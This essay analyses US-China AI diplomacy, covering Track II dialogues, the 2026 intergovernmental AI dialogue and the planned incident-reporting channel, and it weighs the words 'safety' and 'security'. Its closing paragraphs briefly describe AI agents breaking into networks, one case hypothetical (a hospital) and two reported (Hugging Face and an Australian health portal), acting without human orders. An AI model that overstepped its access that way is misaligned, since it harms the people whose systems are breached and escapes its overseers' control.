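Talks between researchers continued to use the term "safety". Diplomats call these talks Track II dialogues because the participants are researchers or former officials who do not speak for their governments. They can explore ideas but cannot commit their governments to an agreement.

The best known of these venues is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helps to convene. Chinese and Western scientists have published a series of statements there warning of existential risks from both loss of control and deliberate misuse of AI systems. Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements. Only "safety", the broader of the two English words, comfortably covers both kinds of risk.

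The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities of May 2025 also kept the word "safety". Researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, drew it up after a meeting in Singapore. The Singaporean government hosted the meeting, which makes it somewhat more official than a typical Track II event. The document divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release. Because it lists research problems, governments that disagree about regulation can still accept it.

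British-Chinese contact also owes much to such arrangements. The British government invited China to Bletchley in 2023 despite strong criticism at home, and China signed the declaration there. Chinese scientists then advised on the International AI Safety Report, which the British government published in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on its expert panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, helped write it. All of this happened before the British institute was renamed. Its best-known later work on Chinese AI, such as the test of Kimi K3, needed no Chinese partner because the testers could examine the models themselves.

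Some Track II dialogues do use the word "security". Fu Ying leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. Scott Singer, first author of the CnAISDA study, also convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment. His closeness to the people he writes about probably gave him access but may also incline him to think well of their intentions.

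### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

The first official American-Chinese meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relays Chinese state radio's account of the meeting. According to that account, the delegations discussed technological risks, global governance and ways to support the development of AI, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The dispute over restrictions was therefore part of the talks from the beginning.

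Later that year Xi and Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report carried by TAG24 in May of that year. The American institute had "safety" in its name throughout the part of this period when Biden was president.

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal hackers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua expected the talks to cover more subjects than in 2024, including the effect of AI on jobs for young people. He also advised the two governments to discuss American chip exports outside the dialogue, to keep the talks friendly.

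China and the United States held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement of 24 September. Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese account of the same statement, names Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, as leaders of the dialogue. Both already led the trade negotiations.

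Neither country put its own institute in charge. The American center's staff or CnAISDA's members could still have helped behind the scenes, but this limits how much the institutes' names could have affected the talks. Bessent's Treasury Department, with which He Lifeng was dealing, had no part in renaming the center.

### "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and "AI Dialogue"

During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two presidents agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the arrangement the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that the White House fact sheet also claimed both leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI". Four days later, Executive Order 14434 required federal agencies to use the term.

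Beijing's texts do not support the claim. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, and Chinese reports usually refer to the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. It also proposed that all parties discuss the question and seek agreement, which implies that they had not yet reached it.

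The ministry replied politely and conceded nothing. Two days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, again spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Each government kept its own name for the talks, but they still agreed on the next round.

The American term spread further on the American side. Voice of America (VOA), the US government's foreign broadcaster, used "SI" in its English reports and explained to readers that most people call it AI. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* refers to "existing SI safety institutions", keeping the word "safety" alongside the new name for the technology.

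These effects on wording are documented. Washington and Beijing argued mildly over what to call the technology, but they had no comparable dispute over "safety" and "security". They did not have to negotiate which kind of protection they wanted, perhaps because every Chinese text used *anquan*, which can mean either.

### The exchange planned for November

The governments had promised another exchange by November 2026. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting of the new dialogue would be. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

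In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), citing Reuters. A week later the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November and adds that officials were preparing the meeting through the trade talks. Whether the delegations met that day remains unconfirmed.

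Several meetings have been called the first. Chinese radio described the Geneva meeting as the first of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the commerce ministry said the same of the session in September 2026. Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, reported that the "inaugural" talks were expected in November. Later reports of a "first" or "second" round will therefore be unclear without a date.

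Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and to launch no major military operation without a person taking part. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned it. So far, the evidence for the agreement is mainly Bessent's account, although Xi's published call for human control is consistent with it.

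The two presidents were further apart on general rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted their positions. China has repeatedly asked for the United Nations to have a central role, which the American position seems to exclude.

### Does "security" mark China as an adversary?

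The word "security" implies an adversary, so a British official who invites a Chinese laboratory to talk about "AI security" might seem to suspect the laboratory while asking for its help. On this view, "safety" suited diplomacy better because an accident can threaten both countries equally.

Chinese officials complain about security thinking. On 13 November 2026 Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on science, technology and AI, and should oppose the tendency to "securitise" and politicise them. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, covers the remarks. Although *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", Chinese speakers can still recognise and dislike the idea of securitising something, and the usual Chinese term for it comes from *anquan*.

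Wang was talking about technology policy, and nothing links his complaint to the London institute's name. He was more likely objecting to American export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries protested, according to Global Times.

The American case also counts against the claim. The Americans chose "standards and innovation", which sounds cooperative, but then published comparisons of American and "adversary AI". Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" the day after the Shenzhen summit. China could learn Washington's view of it from these statements, whatever the center was called. In Britain, Kyle explained "security" to Parliament with a list of weapons and crimes, though he had also spoken of hostile states.

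The order of events also makes it hard to argue that dropping "safety" from the American center's name did serious damage. Official American-Chinese talks stalled after 2024 and resumed in 2026, a year after the name changed. This doesn't show that the renaming helped, because Trump's meetings with Xi, new and more dangerous models and the trade negotiations explain much more. Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua, which has "security" in its own name, has discussed national security with Americans for years.

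It is more plausible that the British institute's intelligence ties limit its cooperation with China. The institute works with a defence laboratory and keeps some of its methods secret, so its staff cannot share much with a Chinese partner. A Chinese laboratory may also hesitate to give information to a body with ties to British intelligence. Those ties date from the 2023 taskforce, before the institute was renamed. The new name made them easier for English readers to notice, but it is conjecture that it changed any Chinese decision.

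### Is a narrow agenda easier to agree on?

Those who prefer a narrow agenda can argue that it helps diplomacy. Neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with AI, and the two can promise to warn each other about serious incidents without agreeing on free speech or discrimination. The agreements since 2024 give this argument some support, because they concern nuclear weapons, military decisions and an incident channel, all of which fall within a defence ministry's remit. Bessent also wanted to discuss the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

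Analysts who spoke to VOA expected the governments to work on incident notification rather than technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still expected some benefit from talks that help each side understand the dangers and build confidence.

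The subjects they chose are narrow, but many are not strictly security subjects. Bessent's possible agenda included AI agents that nobody can control. His plan to compare ways of testing models before release resembles the work the institutes did when they still had "safety" in their names. Xi's most consistent demand has been that AI stay under human control. The Chinese can call all of these subjects *anquan*, but in English much of this is loss of control, which is primarily a safety subject.

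Narrow subjects can also be harder to discuss in detail. Two governments can easily agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but to compare tests for that danger, they would have to reveal what they know about making such weapons and where their own models are strongest. Singer and colleagues describe American policymakers' fear of this kind of disclosure. An exchange on translation errors in multilingual tests, like those the Network ran in 2025, would reveal fewer secrets, even though it addresses a broader idea of safety.

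The United States and China have agreed in principle on the incident channel, but much work remains. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, found no starting date and no explanation of which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. By mid-November the governments had also not said who would staff the channel.

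If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake during a training run, the company would first have to notice and then tell Washington, a step that the center's practices of October 2026 recommend but do not require. Officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing and how much to reveal about the model. Someone in Beijing would then have to receive the warning, believe it and reach the hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules obliging large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other. He thought the staff could work in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies, so the American center might have a part in the dialogue.

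The definition of an incident would matter more for this channel than the name of any institute. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel limited to attacks would fit the narrower meaning of "security", but it would leave out the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health data portal, where the agents acted without a human attacker's orders.
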